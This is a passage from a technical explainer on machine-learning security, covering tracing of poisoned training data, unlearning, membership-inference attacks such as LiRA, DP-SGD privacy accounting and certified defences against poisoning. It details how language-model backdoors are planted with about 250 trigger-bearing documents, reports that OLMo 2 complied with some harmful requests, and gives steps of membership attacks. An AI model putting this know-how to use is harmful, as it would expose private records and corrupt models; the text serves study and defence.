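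Some methods identify the source of poisoned data without identifying individual records. Rose and colleagues designed UTrace for data owners who train a model together, using cryptography to hide their data from one another. UTrace compares gradients, which show how training on a record would change the model's parameters. A record is suspicious if its gradient points in nearly the same direction as a misclassified input's, because training on that record would have made the model more likely to make that mistake. UTrace scores each owner by averaging the scores of their most suspicious records, so thousands of good records don't dilute the effect of a few bad ones. Copying the poison to a second owner doesn't lower either owner's score.

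Rose and colleagues tested this with ten owners and a threshold meant to give 0.1% false alarms. Against a standard backdoor, UTrace caught 99.8% of malicious owners when there was one and 95.5% when there were four. Against Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack, it caught only half when there was one and none when there were four. It still ranked a malicious owner first every time, so an investigator would know whom to examine first, but a high rank alone would not justify an accusation.

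*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of tracing to federated learning, where participants train a model on their own computers and share only their changes to it.

### Tracing behaviour in large language models

Large language models are harder to trace because each record's effect is spread over billions of parameters. A traditional tool, the influence function, estimates how the model's output would change if one record counted slightly more in training. Shan and colleagues tried it on a large image dataset and gave up after running it for 15 days on four graphics processors.

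*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal activity instead. For each training record, the method computes the model's internal representation of the prompt and what change to it would make the recorded answer more likely. It then looks for the training records that most resemble the bad answer in both respects.

In one study, researchers planted a backdoor in 5% of a set of 5,000 training examples and traced it in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At least 99.9% of the 100 records that their method ranked highest were poisoned, compared with about 3% to 5% for influence functions, which did no better than picking at random. In a related test on harmful training examples, their method took 22 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model, while influence functions took 20 hours. It also remained accurate on a 70-billion-parameter model. But the datasets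 were small, and every backdoored example contained the same trigger. An attacker who varied the poison more could be harder to trace.

A record's measured influence can also change between training runs because training is random. *f-INE* (2025) therefore treats influence as a statistical test and applies this test to a language model trained on deliberately biased text about Joe Biden and abortion.

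In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced an accidental fault in OLMo 2, an open language model with published training data. The model usually refused harmful requests, but complied with about 7.6% of them when the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. The fault came from the 378,341 pairs of answers used to teach the model which answers to prefer. In some pairs, the preferred answer was the harmful one.

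Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs by how closely each matched the bad behaviour, then retrained the model without the highest-ranked ones to check whether those pairs had caused it. Removing the top 30,000 pairs cut harmful answers by 63%, compared with about 13% when they removed 30,000 random pairs.

The provenance of the pairs was useful too. Twenty language models had written the answers, and a few had written far more than their share of the bad ones. Removing all the data from four of these models cut harmful answers by 85%, with no loss on a mathematics test. This is some of the best evidence that provenance records help with removal, but the 85% result is not directly comparable with the 63% result. It used a different ranking method, and the four models probably supplied more than 30,000 pairs. With the ranking method used for the 63% result, removing four models' data cut harmful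 answers by 69%.

Ranking all the pairs with their method cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for using another language model to judge each pair. Retraining cost extra.

### Removing the poison

Deleting poisoned records from the database does not change a model already trained on them. The most reliable remedy is to retrain from a point before the bad data entered training, using only the remaining records. This costs about as much as the original training run. That may be acceptable for the hospital group, which only adapts an existing model, but it is very expensive for the developer of a large base model.

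Sharded retraining reduces the computation needed to remove records. Before training, the engineers divide the data into, say, ten parts called shards. They train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers by vote. If they later need to remove records, they retrain only the models whose shards contained them. Saving copies of each model during training reduces the computation further, because the engineers can restart from the last copy made before the bad records were used.

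The amount of retraining depends on where the bad records are. If the engineers had assigned scans to shards at random, 20 poisoned scans would on average affect about nine of the ten shards, and retraining would take nearly as much computation as starting again. If they had used provenance records to keep each clinic in its own shard, poison from one clinic would affect only one model, and retraining would take about a tenth of the computation. Before anyone noticed the poison, it would also have affected only one of the ten models' votes. But each model learns from a single clinic's patients and equipment, so it may be less accurate, and the service has to run ten models for every scan.

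Approximate unlearning avoids retraining from scratch. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a version for text summarisation models that uses influence functions to find suspicious training examples, then adjusts the model in the direction opposite to normal training on those examples. This takes less computation than retraining, but it does not guarantee that the result matches a model trained without them. Rose and colleagues found that the approximate unlearning used in earlier tracing methods differs significantly from true removal, and that attackers can exploit the difference.

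Engineers can also keep the suspicious records and change how the model learns from them. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a way to suppress the influence of toxic examples during training. Xiao and Aranguri swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs. This cut harmful answers by 78%, more than deleting those pairs did, but the model's score on the mathematics test fell from 72.5% to about 68%.

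If the supplier's base model contains a backdoor, retraining the same copy on clean clinic scans may not remove it, so the group needs a clean base model as well. Filtering records before retraining can also affect a differential privacy guarantee, because the choice of which records to keep depends on private data.

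## How does differentially private training limit membership inference?

Models leak membership because training adjusts them to lower the loss only on the training records. The finished model therefore usually has a lower loss, meaning more confidence in the right answer, on those records than on similar new ones. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, trained image classifiers that labelled every training image correctly but only 60% to 90% of new ones.

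This gap, called overfitting, explains only part of the leakage. Carlini and colleagues also found pairs of models with the same gap where one was 100 times more vulnerable than the other. Vulnerability also depends heavily on the individual record. A typical scan resembles thousands of others, so a model would classify it about as well without having trained on it. If a scan is very unusual or mislabelled, the model may be able to reproduce its label only by memorising it.

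Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, measured how much this risk varies between images. They trained 20,000 models, each on a random half of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attack identified about 4% of members overall, but it succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most vulnerable image. The images most at risk included people labelled "truck" and a boat on land.

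### From a loss threshold to LiRA

The simplest attack guesses that an image was in the training set, and so is a "member", if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. On one CIFAR-10 model, this attack was right 60% of the time when half the images were members, but it could not confidently identify individual members. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were members, because some images are so easy that any model has a low loss on them.

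Attackers can correct for this with shadow models, the similar models that they train themselves for comparison. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, does this separately for every record:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the target record and half without it.
2. For each one, the attacker notes the confidence p that it gives to the record's correct label and converts it to φ = ln(p / (1 − p)). These values roughly follow a bell curve, while raw confidences bunch up near 0 or 1.
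3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the models trained with the record, with mean μ_in and variance σ_in², and another to the models trained without it, with mean μ_out and variance σ_out².
4. The attacker queries the real service, computes φ from its answer and calculates

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²),

where N is the height of the bell curve at φ. A large Λ is evidence of membership.

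Suppose shadow models trained with a patient's scan have an average φ of 3 (about 95% confidence) and those trained without it have an average of 1 (about 73%), with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the service's answer gives φ = 3, then Λ = e² ≈ 7.4, which means this answer is about seven times as likely if the scan was in the training data. For an easy scan, both averages might be 3. The same answer then gives Λ = 1, which is no evidence either way, although a loss threshold would probably flag the scan as training data.

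Thresholding a likelihood ratio is the best possible test at any given false-positive rate, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. LiRA only approximates that test, because it uses one number from the model's output and assumes that number is normally distributed. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it still found 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, while the loss threshold found none on either.

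LiRA needs many shadow models (256 in these tests), but each took only about six minutes to train. The attacker does not need any of the service's training data, since shadow models trained on entirely separate images worked just as well, provided the images came from the same kind of source.

Hiding the confidence values does not stop these attacks either. Aerni and colleagues studied HAMP, a defence that replaces the model's confidences with random ones but keeps the labels in the same order. They sent the model 18 shifted or mirrored copies of each image and recorded which ones it labelled correctly. This attack found almost three times as many members as LiRA did.

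### The strongest attacks in 2025 and 2026

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that ordinary measures against overfitting, or starting from a pre-trained model, remove much of LiRA's advantage without reducing the classifier's accuracy. The usual tests also assume that half of the candidate records are members. At LiRA's true and false positive rates on CIFAR-10, about 99% of the records it flagged would then be members. If only 1% of the candidates were members, the figure would fall to about 46%.

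For language models, the risk depends heavily on how often training repeats each text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters to run LiRA at this scale. When each model saw its training text once, as is common in large training runs, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7 and was only 0.553 for the largest model. For a 44-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.620 after one pass through its data to 0.744 when it trained twice on half as much.

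Developers who adapt a language model to a small private dataset often repeat the data several times, so these models leak much more. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that needs no shadow models, only the original base model and access to token probabilities. The attacker looks at the places in a text where the adapted model's top guess for the next token is wrong. If the model was trained on that text, the correct token is usually more probable than it was in the base model. The attacker divides the total increase in log-probability at these places by the total decrease, and a high ratio suggests that the text was in the training data.

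On GPT-2, a small language model, this attack found 14.0% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 1.8% for the best earlier method. The attack's success also depends on how developers adapt the model. When they updated all 7 billion parameters of Llama-2, the attack found 99.0% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. When they used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, it found 17.6%. LoRA reduces leakage considerably but does not guarantee a limit on it.

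### One step of DP-SGD

In ordinary training, the program repeatedly takes a batch of records, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An unusual record can have a very large gradient and pull the parameters strongly towards values that fit it.

DP-SGD changes this step so that no record can have much influence:

1. Sample a batch by including each of the n training records independently with probability q.
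2. Compute the gradient g of each record in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient to length C. If g is longer than C, multiply it by C/‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is its length. Otherwise, leave it alone.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every parameter's total.
5. Divide the result by the expected batch size, qn.
6. Use this noisy average to update the parameters.

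The number σ is called the noise multiplier. In a batch of 500 scans with C = 1 and σ = 1, after the division, any one scan can move the average gradient by at most 1/500, or 0.002. The noise in each parameter also has a standard deviation of 0.002, so it can mask one scan's contribution. A pattern that all 500 scans share can move the average by up to 1, so the model can still learn it. But the noise affects every parameter, and a large model has millions of them, so DP-SGD usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

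### How an accountant finds ε and δ

A program called a privacy accountant calculates the guarantee for the whole training run. It needs only the sampling rate q, the noise multiplier σ, the number of steps T and a choice of δ, not the training data.

The accountant tracks the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability with a record to its probability without it. The loss is 0 if the outcome is equally likely either way, and 1 if it is e times as likely with the record. Because the loss depends on random noise, the accountant works with its whole distribution.

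In a single step, one record can shift the sum of the gradients by at most the clipping norm C, while the noise has a standard deviation of σC. An attacker who saw the noisy sum would have to distinguish two bell curves whose centres are at most 1/σ standard deviations apart. Sampling makes this harder because, at a sampling rate q of 1%, the record is absent from 99% of batches and the attacker does not know which ones.

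The losses from all T steps add up, but some are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel. The accountant calculates a value of ε that the total exceeds with probability at most δ. In the usual range, ε grows roughly in proportion to q and to the square root of T, and more noise lowers it. In a language-model experiment in *LLM-CEG* (2026), ε = 8 required a noise multiplier of about 0.69, ε = 2 required 1.32, and ε = 0.5 required 3.91.

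The result holds even if the attacker sees the noisy gradient from every step. It also covers anything computed from the finished model, so more queries to the service cannot raise ε.

### The limit on any membership test

Any membership test, however clever, divides the possible models into those for which the attacker says "member" and those for which they say "non-member". Let S be the set that leads to "member", D a dataset with the target record and D′ the same dataset without it. The true-positive rate (TPR) is then Pr[M(D) ∈ S], and the false-positive rate (FPR) is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. Putting these into the definition of differential privacy gives

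TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The definition also holds with D and D′ swapped, and for the models outside S. The probability of saying "non-member" is 1 − FPR without the record and 1 − TPR with it, so

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ.

Rearranging this gives

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − FPR − δ).

An attack must satisfy both inequalities, so the lower value in each row below is the limit. The table uses a false-positive rate of 0.1% and ignores δ, which might be 0.002% for 50,000 records and would barely change these numbers.

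| ε | e^ε · FPR | 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − FPR) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 63.2% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 86.5% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 298% | 99.97% |

Differentially private training with ε = 1 guarantees that an attacker who mistakes one in 1,000 non-members for members can correctly identify fewer than three in 1,000 members. At ε = 8, the guarantee allows an almost perfect attack. LiRA identified 8.4% of members at the same error rate on an undefended CIFAR-10 model, and the guarantee rules out that level of success only when ε is below about 4.4.

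The rearranged inequality matters more when an attacker wants to identify nearly all members. At ε = 1, an attacker who correctly identifies 90% of members would also wrongly label at least 73% of non-members as members.

### Attacks on models trained with and without DP-SGD

Aerni and colleagues compared DP-SGD with five other defences without proven privacy guarantees. For each defence, they trained 64 models on CIFAR-10, using the same 49,500 images for every model and including each of the other 500 in the training data of a random half of the models. They then attacked each model, using the other 63 as shadow models.

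They ran the test once with 500 ordinary images and once with 500 canaries, which are records designed to be as vulnerable as the worst cases in real data. Most of the canaries were mislabelled or came from a different collection. These are some of the true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

| Training method | Accuracy | Ordinary images | Canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |
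| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| DFKD (trains the final model on synthetic images) | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, ε above 3,000 | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, ε above 100 million | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for still higher accuracy | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

DP-SGD cut the attack's success on canaries from 100% to 2.7%, even with an ε above 3,000, which is too large to guarantee anything in practice. Guaranteeing that no attack could exceed 2.7% would require an ε of about 3.3. DFKD looked safer than most of the other defences on ordinary images but failed badly on the canaries.

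Carlini and colleagues had earlier run LiRA against small CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with several combinations of clipping and noise. Clipping alone made the attack much weaker, even though it gives no differential privacy. With looser clipping and a noise multiplier of only 0.2, the attack did no better than chance. At a clipping norm of C = 5, that noise reduced accuracy from 78.5% to 77.1%, though both figures are far below those of an ordinary CIFAR-10 model.

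Results on language models are consistent with this but come from weaker attacks. In *LLM-CEG*, a loss-based attack had an AUC of about 0.51 at ε = 8, ε = 2 and ε = 0.5. In all three models, the gap in loss between members and non-members was about nine times smaller than in the model trained without differential privacy. The attack was too weak to tell the three models apart, so these results do not show that ε = 8 is as safe as ε = 0.5. The model with ε = 0.5 had also learned little. Its training loss was still 6.08 after ten passes, compared with 1.04 at ε = 8 and 0.15 without differential privacy.

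*Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test on a model that several participants trained together without pooling their data. Differential privacy reduced the success of three simple attacks. Protection was best overall at ε = 3, and lowering ε to 1 did not consistently improve it.

### Why attacks fall short of the limit

The differential privacy guarantee covers a much stronger attacker than a typical customer of the hospital group. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) describes several versions of the membership guessing game. In most tests, a referee draws the records at random and averages the results over many records and datasets. The version closest to differential privacy uses a fixed, worst-case record and dataset, and the attacker knows every other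 record.

A real attacker rarely knows the other training records, so their effect on the model adds uncertainty, much like extra noise. Customers also see only the finished model's answers, while the privacy loss is calculated as if they could see every step of training.

Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, calculated how much protection comes from an attacker's uncertainty about the other training records. Their attacker has a list of candidate records and knows that a random half were in the training data, but not which half. For one private algorithm with ε = 7.5, this attacker could guess membership correctly at most 52.5% of the time on certain datasets, while an attacker who knew all the other records could in principle be right more than 99.9% of the time. However, the 52.5% limit is for an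 algorithm that chooses one option from a fixed list, not for DP-SGD. In their simulations, the protection also weakened when the data were more spread out, because outliers are easier to detect.

### Is a large ε defensible?

The case for a large ε is that it works against known attacks and reduces accuracy less than a small one. Companies already use values of 7 or more, and Lowy and colleagues argue that a guarantee against an attacker who knows every other record may be more than many services need. Aerni and colleagues found that DP-SGD with an ε too large to give a meaningful guarantee still protected canaries far better than the other defences at similar accuracy. A developer who would otherwise use one of those defences, or none, has good reason to prefer DP-SGD with little noise.

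The argument against relying on a large ε is that the protection rests on experiments, and the next attack may be stronger. *Stolen Memories* (2019) describes an attack that uses the model's parameters and warns, based on tests on privately trained models, that the benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted". LiRA was about ten times as successful as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates, so some defences that looked safe before it appeared may not have been. A large ε also does not show where protection ends. In tests by Aerni and colleagues, increasing accuracy from 91.1% to 91.9% also increased the attack's success on canaries from 9.5% to 63.2%.

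Experiments can therefore justify using a large ε as a defence, provided that someone has attacked the model's most vulnerable records with the best current methods. The hospital group should not present it to patients as a mathematical guarantee. The group has particular reason for caution because some of its possible attackers know more than an ordinary customer would. A clinic knows all of its own records, and an insider on the data team may know nearly everyone's. Someone who can also poison the training data can make other people's records easier to detect, as a later section explains.

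### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee weakens when the same record appears more than once. If k records change together, group privacy raises ε to as much as kε and also increases δ. With ε = 1 and three copies of a scan, the limit on the true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives rises from 0.27% to about 2%. Copies can also undermine defences that have no formal guarantee. Aerni and colleagues attacked SELENA, which is designed to hide each record by using only models that did not train on it. Their attack found 13.8% of mislabelled canaries, but 52.7% when half the models had also trained on a correctly labelled copy.

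The same arithmetic applies to a patient with several different scans. If the guarantee for each scan is ε = 1, a patient with eight scans has a guarantee of only ε = 8, which barely limits a membership test. Salem and colleagues distinguish the goal of learning whether a person contributed any data from that of learning whether a particular record was used. The engineers can make the patient the unit of privacy by sampling patients instead of scans and combining the gradients from all of a patient's scans before clipping.

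DP-SGD also protects only the records used in the private part of training. If the hospital group downloads a base model and adapts it with DP-SGD, the guarantee covers the clinics' patients but not the people whose data the supplier used to train the base model.

Differential privacy does not hide facts about a whole population. Salem and colleagues call the search for such facts property inference. Carlini and colleagues cite a classifier, trained on logs from Bitcoin machines, that revealed whether those machines had a particular security update. The hospital group's model might likewise reveal that tuberculosis is common among one clinic's patients. Anyone who knew that a person attended that clinic could then make a better guess about that person's health, even if their scan had never been in the training data. To hide such a fact, the group would have to make the clinic its unit of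 privacy. With only ten clinics, the noise needed to hide any one of them would keep the model from learning much.

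## What protection against poisoning can be proved from differential privacy?

Differential privacy limits the effect of a single forged record, but a poisoner usually changes more than one, and the limit weakens with each.

### From one record to k records

Suppose a technician changes k of the hospital group's scans. Call the clean dataset D₀ and the poisoned one Dₖ, and imagine making the changes one at a time, so that each dataset in the sequence differs from the next in one record. For any set S of possible models, the definition of differential privacy gives

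Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] + δ.

The same inequality links D₂ to D₁. Substituting the first into the second gives

Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] + δ(1 + e^ε).

After k steps, the result is the group privacy bound:

Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] + δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

Suppose that one clean training run in a million would produce a model with a particular backdoor by chance. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, a poisoner who changes 10 records can raise that probability to at most 0.017%, and one who changes 50 can raise it to at most 1.4%. At 100 records the bound exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee. Most of each bound comes from δ. If δ were zero, the bound at 100 records would be 2.2%. A δ small enough to protect one patient can therefore be much too large to protect against a batch of poisoned records.

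### A limit on the attacker's success

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used group privacy to limit what a poisoner can achieve on average. Their attacker knows the whole training set and the training procedure, but not the random noise used in training, and can alter, add or delete up to k records.

A cost C gives every possible model a number, which is lower the closer the model is to what the attacker wants. For example, C could be the model's loss on a few chosen scans with the attacker's false labels. Because training is random, the attacker tries to lower the expected cost J, the average of C over many training runs.

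Suppose that C is never negative and δ is zero. The average of C then equals the area under the curve of Pr[C > a], as a runs upwards from zero. By group privacy, poisoning k records cannot push this probability below e^(−kε) times its clean value at any a. The same therefore holds for the whole area:

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean).

To divide the expected cost by τ, an attacker must change at least ln(τ)/ε records, rounded up:

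| ε | To halve the cost | To cut it to a tenth | To cut it to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70 | 231 | 461 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 24 | 47 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These are the fewest records that could be enough. At ε = 1, the theorem does not rule out halving the cost with a single record, but such an attack may not exist. The attacks Ma and colleagues built fell well short of the limit.

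With δ above zero, the result is weaker and also requires C to have a maximum, C_max. If B = C_max · δ/(e^ε − 1), then

J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) · (J(clean) + B) − B,

or zero if that is larger. Without δ, an attacker can never bring the expected cost all the way to zero, but this bound does reach zero after enough changes. For a cost between 0 and 1 with a clean average of 0.5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, it reaches zero at 86 records. That makes little practical difference, because the bound without δ would by then allow a cost of less than 0.02% of its clean value.

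### The problem of 250 documents

How useful these limits are depends on how many poisoned records a real attacker needs. Researchers mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured that number for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant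 to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text, but this did not weaken the attack. When the researchers adapted an existing 8-billion-parameter model, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

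For k = 250, ε must be below ln(2)/250, or about 0.003, to guarantee even that an attacker cannot halve the expected cost. Models trained with differential privacy commonly have an ε between 1 and 8, and a language model mentioned earlier had learned little at 0.5. The required ε is even smaller if the unit of privacy is a sequence of 512 tokens, because the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and 250 of them would count as more than 800 records.

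More training data lowers ε because each record appears in a smaller share of the batches. With the same noise, batch size and number of passes, ε is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the dataset's size. Twenty times as much data would divide ε by about 4.5, but lowering it from 1 to 0.003 would take over 100,000 times as much.

Souly and colleagues used ordinary training, so their results do not show that 250 documents would plant a backdoor in a model trained with DP-SGD. They also studied a simple backdoor and did not test whether it survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor. The results do show that a proof covering a handful of records is far from covering a low-effort attack on a large language model.

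### Certifying one prediction

A per-prediction certificate guarantees that the predicted class for an input would stay the same if an attacker had changed up to R training records. A doctor cannot get this guarantee for a particular scan from a limit on average cost. Certified accuracy at R is the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified for R changes.

To get a poisoning certificate from differential privacy, the engineers train many models on the same data, each with fresh noise, and take the majority answer. Suppose 95% of training runs produce a model that reports pneumonia for a scan, and 5% produce one that reports clear lungs. If training has ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, changing k records can raise the share for "clear" to at most 5% × e^(0.1k). This bound stays below half up to k = 23, so the certificate covers 23 records. At ε = 1, it covers only two.

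The certificate also works when someone has already poisoned the data, because the privacy bound applies in both directions. If the certificate covers 23 changes and the attacker made at most 23, training on the clean data would have given the same majority answer. That answer may still be wrong, since the certificate only shows that the poisoning did not cause the error.

The engineers cannot know exactly what share of training runs would give each answer, so they estimate it from the models they have. Even if 1,000 models all agree, the engineers can only conclude with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.3% of runs would give that answer. At ε = 1, they can therefore establish protection against at most four poisoned records from a unanimous vote, and using 10,000 models raises this limit only to six.

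### Getting more from the same training

Multiplying ε by k fails to count much of the protection that DP-SGD gives. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) obtains larger certificates by using the whole privacy profile, a curve giving the smallest δ that a training procedure satisfies at each ε. A single pair (ε, δ) is one point on this curve, and the best point for a certificate depends on how strongly the models agree.

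They also calculate the curve for R changed records directly. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, each batch had an average of 128 of the 50,000 training images. If 100 of the training images are poisoned, about 77% of batches contain none of them, and hardly any contain more than a few. The calculation weights each possible number of poisoned images in a batch by its probability and allows a shift of one clipping norm for each poisoned image.

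An analysis needs to treat additions and removals separately. An attacker with 100 changes could add 100 records, remove 100, or do some of each. Merging these cases into one curve can combine the worst parts of several attacks that nobody could carry out together. Saxena and colleagues instead check all 101 combinations and use the weakest certificate.

With their settings (a noise multiplier of 3 and eight passes through the data), DP-SGD behaves much like plain Gaussian noise. By a rough calculation, each changed record can then shift the outcome of the whole training run by about 0.048 standard deviations. If 99% of models agree on an image's label, the majority survives any shift smaller than 2.33 standard deviations, so the certificate covers 48 additions or removals. Simple group privacy would cover only about 25, based on the same training's ε of about 0.15 at δ = 0.00001.

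Saxena and colleagues also found a mistake in *Enhancing the Antidote* (2023), by Liu, Cullen and colleagues. Liu and colleagues calculated the chance that a batch contains at least one of r changed records, which is 1 − (1 − q)^r for a sampling rate q, but then assumed that these records could together move the sum of the gradients by only one clipping norm. They can move it by r clipping norms. The corrected formula keeps the sampling probability but divides the noise multiplier by r. For ten records, a multiplier of 3 becomes 0.3, so certificates from the original formula can overstate the protection. The corrected formula is pessimistic, because it treats every batch with any changed record as if it contained all r of them.

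### Votes from separate partitions

Engineers can also obtain certificates without adding noise. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020) trains one model on each partition of the data and has the models vote, as in sharded retraining. It assigns each record to a partition using a fixed rule that depends only on the record itself, such as the sum of an image's pixel values. Adding or removing one record therefore affects only one partition, and so changes at most one vote.

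The certificate is calculated by counting votes. Suppose 35 of 50 models predict pneumonia and 15 predict clear lungs. Each changed vote narrows the gap by two, so nine changes leave pneumonia ahead by 26 to 24. A tenth produces a tie, which the certificate covers only if the tie-breaking rule selects pneumonia. Altering an existing record counts as two changes because the old version may leave one partition and the new version may enter another.

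Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and a set of about 39,000 German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of additions or removals at which certified accuracy is 50%:

| Dataset | Partitions | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes at 50% certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
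| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With more partitions, an attacker must overturn more votes, but each model has less data to learn from. Digits are easy enough to classify that 3,000 weak models, each trained on about 20 images, still produce an accurate combined vote. On CIFAR-10, even 50 partitions reduce accuracy a great deal, and nine changes are only 0.018% of the training set. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) extends DPA by using each record in several models, which can produce larger certificates.

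DPA does much better if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn general visual features from all the images and use only its own partition's labels. With 1,000 partitions on CIFAR-10, this version was 89.0% accurate, and its certified accuracy was still 50% at 392 changed labels. Provenance records could help to justify the assumption that only labels can be changed. If the hospital group's scanners sign each image as they produce it, but staff type in the diagnoses later, an insider may be able to alter the labels but not the images.

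If reliable records of origin are used to give each clinic its own partition, as in the sharding example earlier, the certificate could also be stated in compromised clinics instead of scans. With ten clinics and an eight-to-two vote, it would cover two compromised clinics, or three if ties go to the original majority, provided no attacker can submit data under another clinic's name.

DPA does not protect against membership inference. Its models train without random noise, so the system has no differential privacy guarantee, and each model can memorise the records in its own small partition.

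### Covering the trigger

A certificate against poisoning can also help against a backdoor if the engineers compute it for the scan that carries the trigger. It then guarantees that the models would have given this scan the same answer without the poisoning. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that DPA protects against backdoors in this way, provided the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. This assumption is usually reasonable for a small mark in the corner of an X-ray.

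Saxena and colleagues drop this assumption by also adding Gaussian noise to the scan before each model classifies it. They combine the privacy profile of this noise with that of the training, and the resulting certificate covers changes to both the training data and the scan. The method works with both DPA and DP-SGD. If an attacker changes R records, the chance that a randomly chosen one of N partitions is affected is at most R/N, and this bound is DPA's contribution to the combined profile.

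Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, cover a wider range of attacks and kinds of noise. Their certificates assume four limits on the attacker: how many training records they can alter, how far they can change each image, whether they can change labels, and how far they can change the later query. Before training each model, the engineers draw a random sample of the data and can add noise to its images and labels. The certificate depends on how much the clean and poisoned data can differ after noise is added, as measured by f-divergences. These measure the difference between two probability distributions, and they include the measure behind the privacy profile.

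Random sampling greatly reduces the number of poisoned images that the noise has to hide. If 2% of the images are poisoned, a sample of 100 contains two on average, and the noise has to hide only those. RAB, an earlier method from Weber and colleagues, adds noise to the entire training set, so it has to hide every poisoned image. Rose and Oprea compared RAB with their own sampling-based method against backdoors on a version of MNIST with only the digits 1 and 7. RAB's certified accuracy was negligible once the attacker could alter more than 0.5% of the images. Their method's certified accuracy was still above 45% when the attacker could alter 2%, or about 260 images.

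That figure is for an easy task with two classes and a very small trigger. The certificate allowed pixel changes whose squares sum to at most 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is enough to turn a single pixel from black to white. A visible sticker would exceed the limit many times over. Limiting how far the attacker can alter each training image also soon stops helping as the limit is raised. On MNIST, the certificates at a limit of 2 were nearly the same as those from random sampling alone, which allow unlimited changes. Adding noise to the labels helped only with two classes.

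### More privacy can certify fewer predictions

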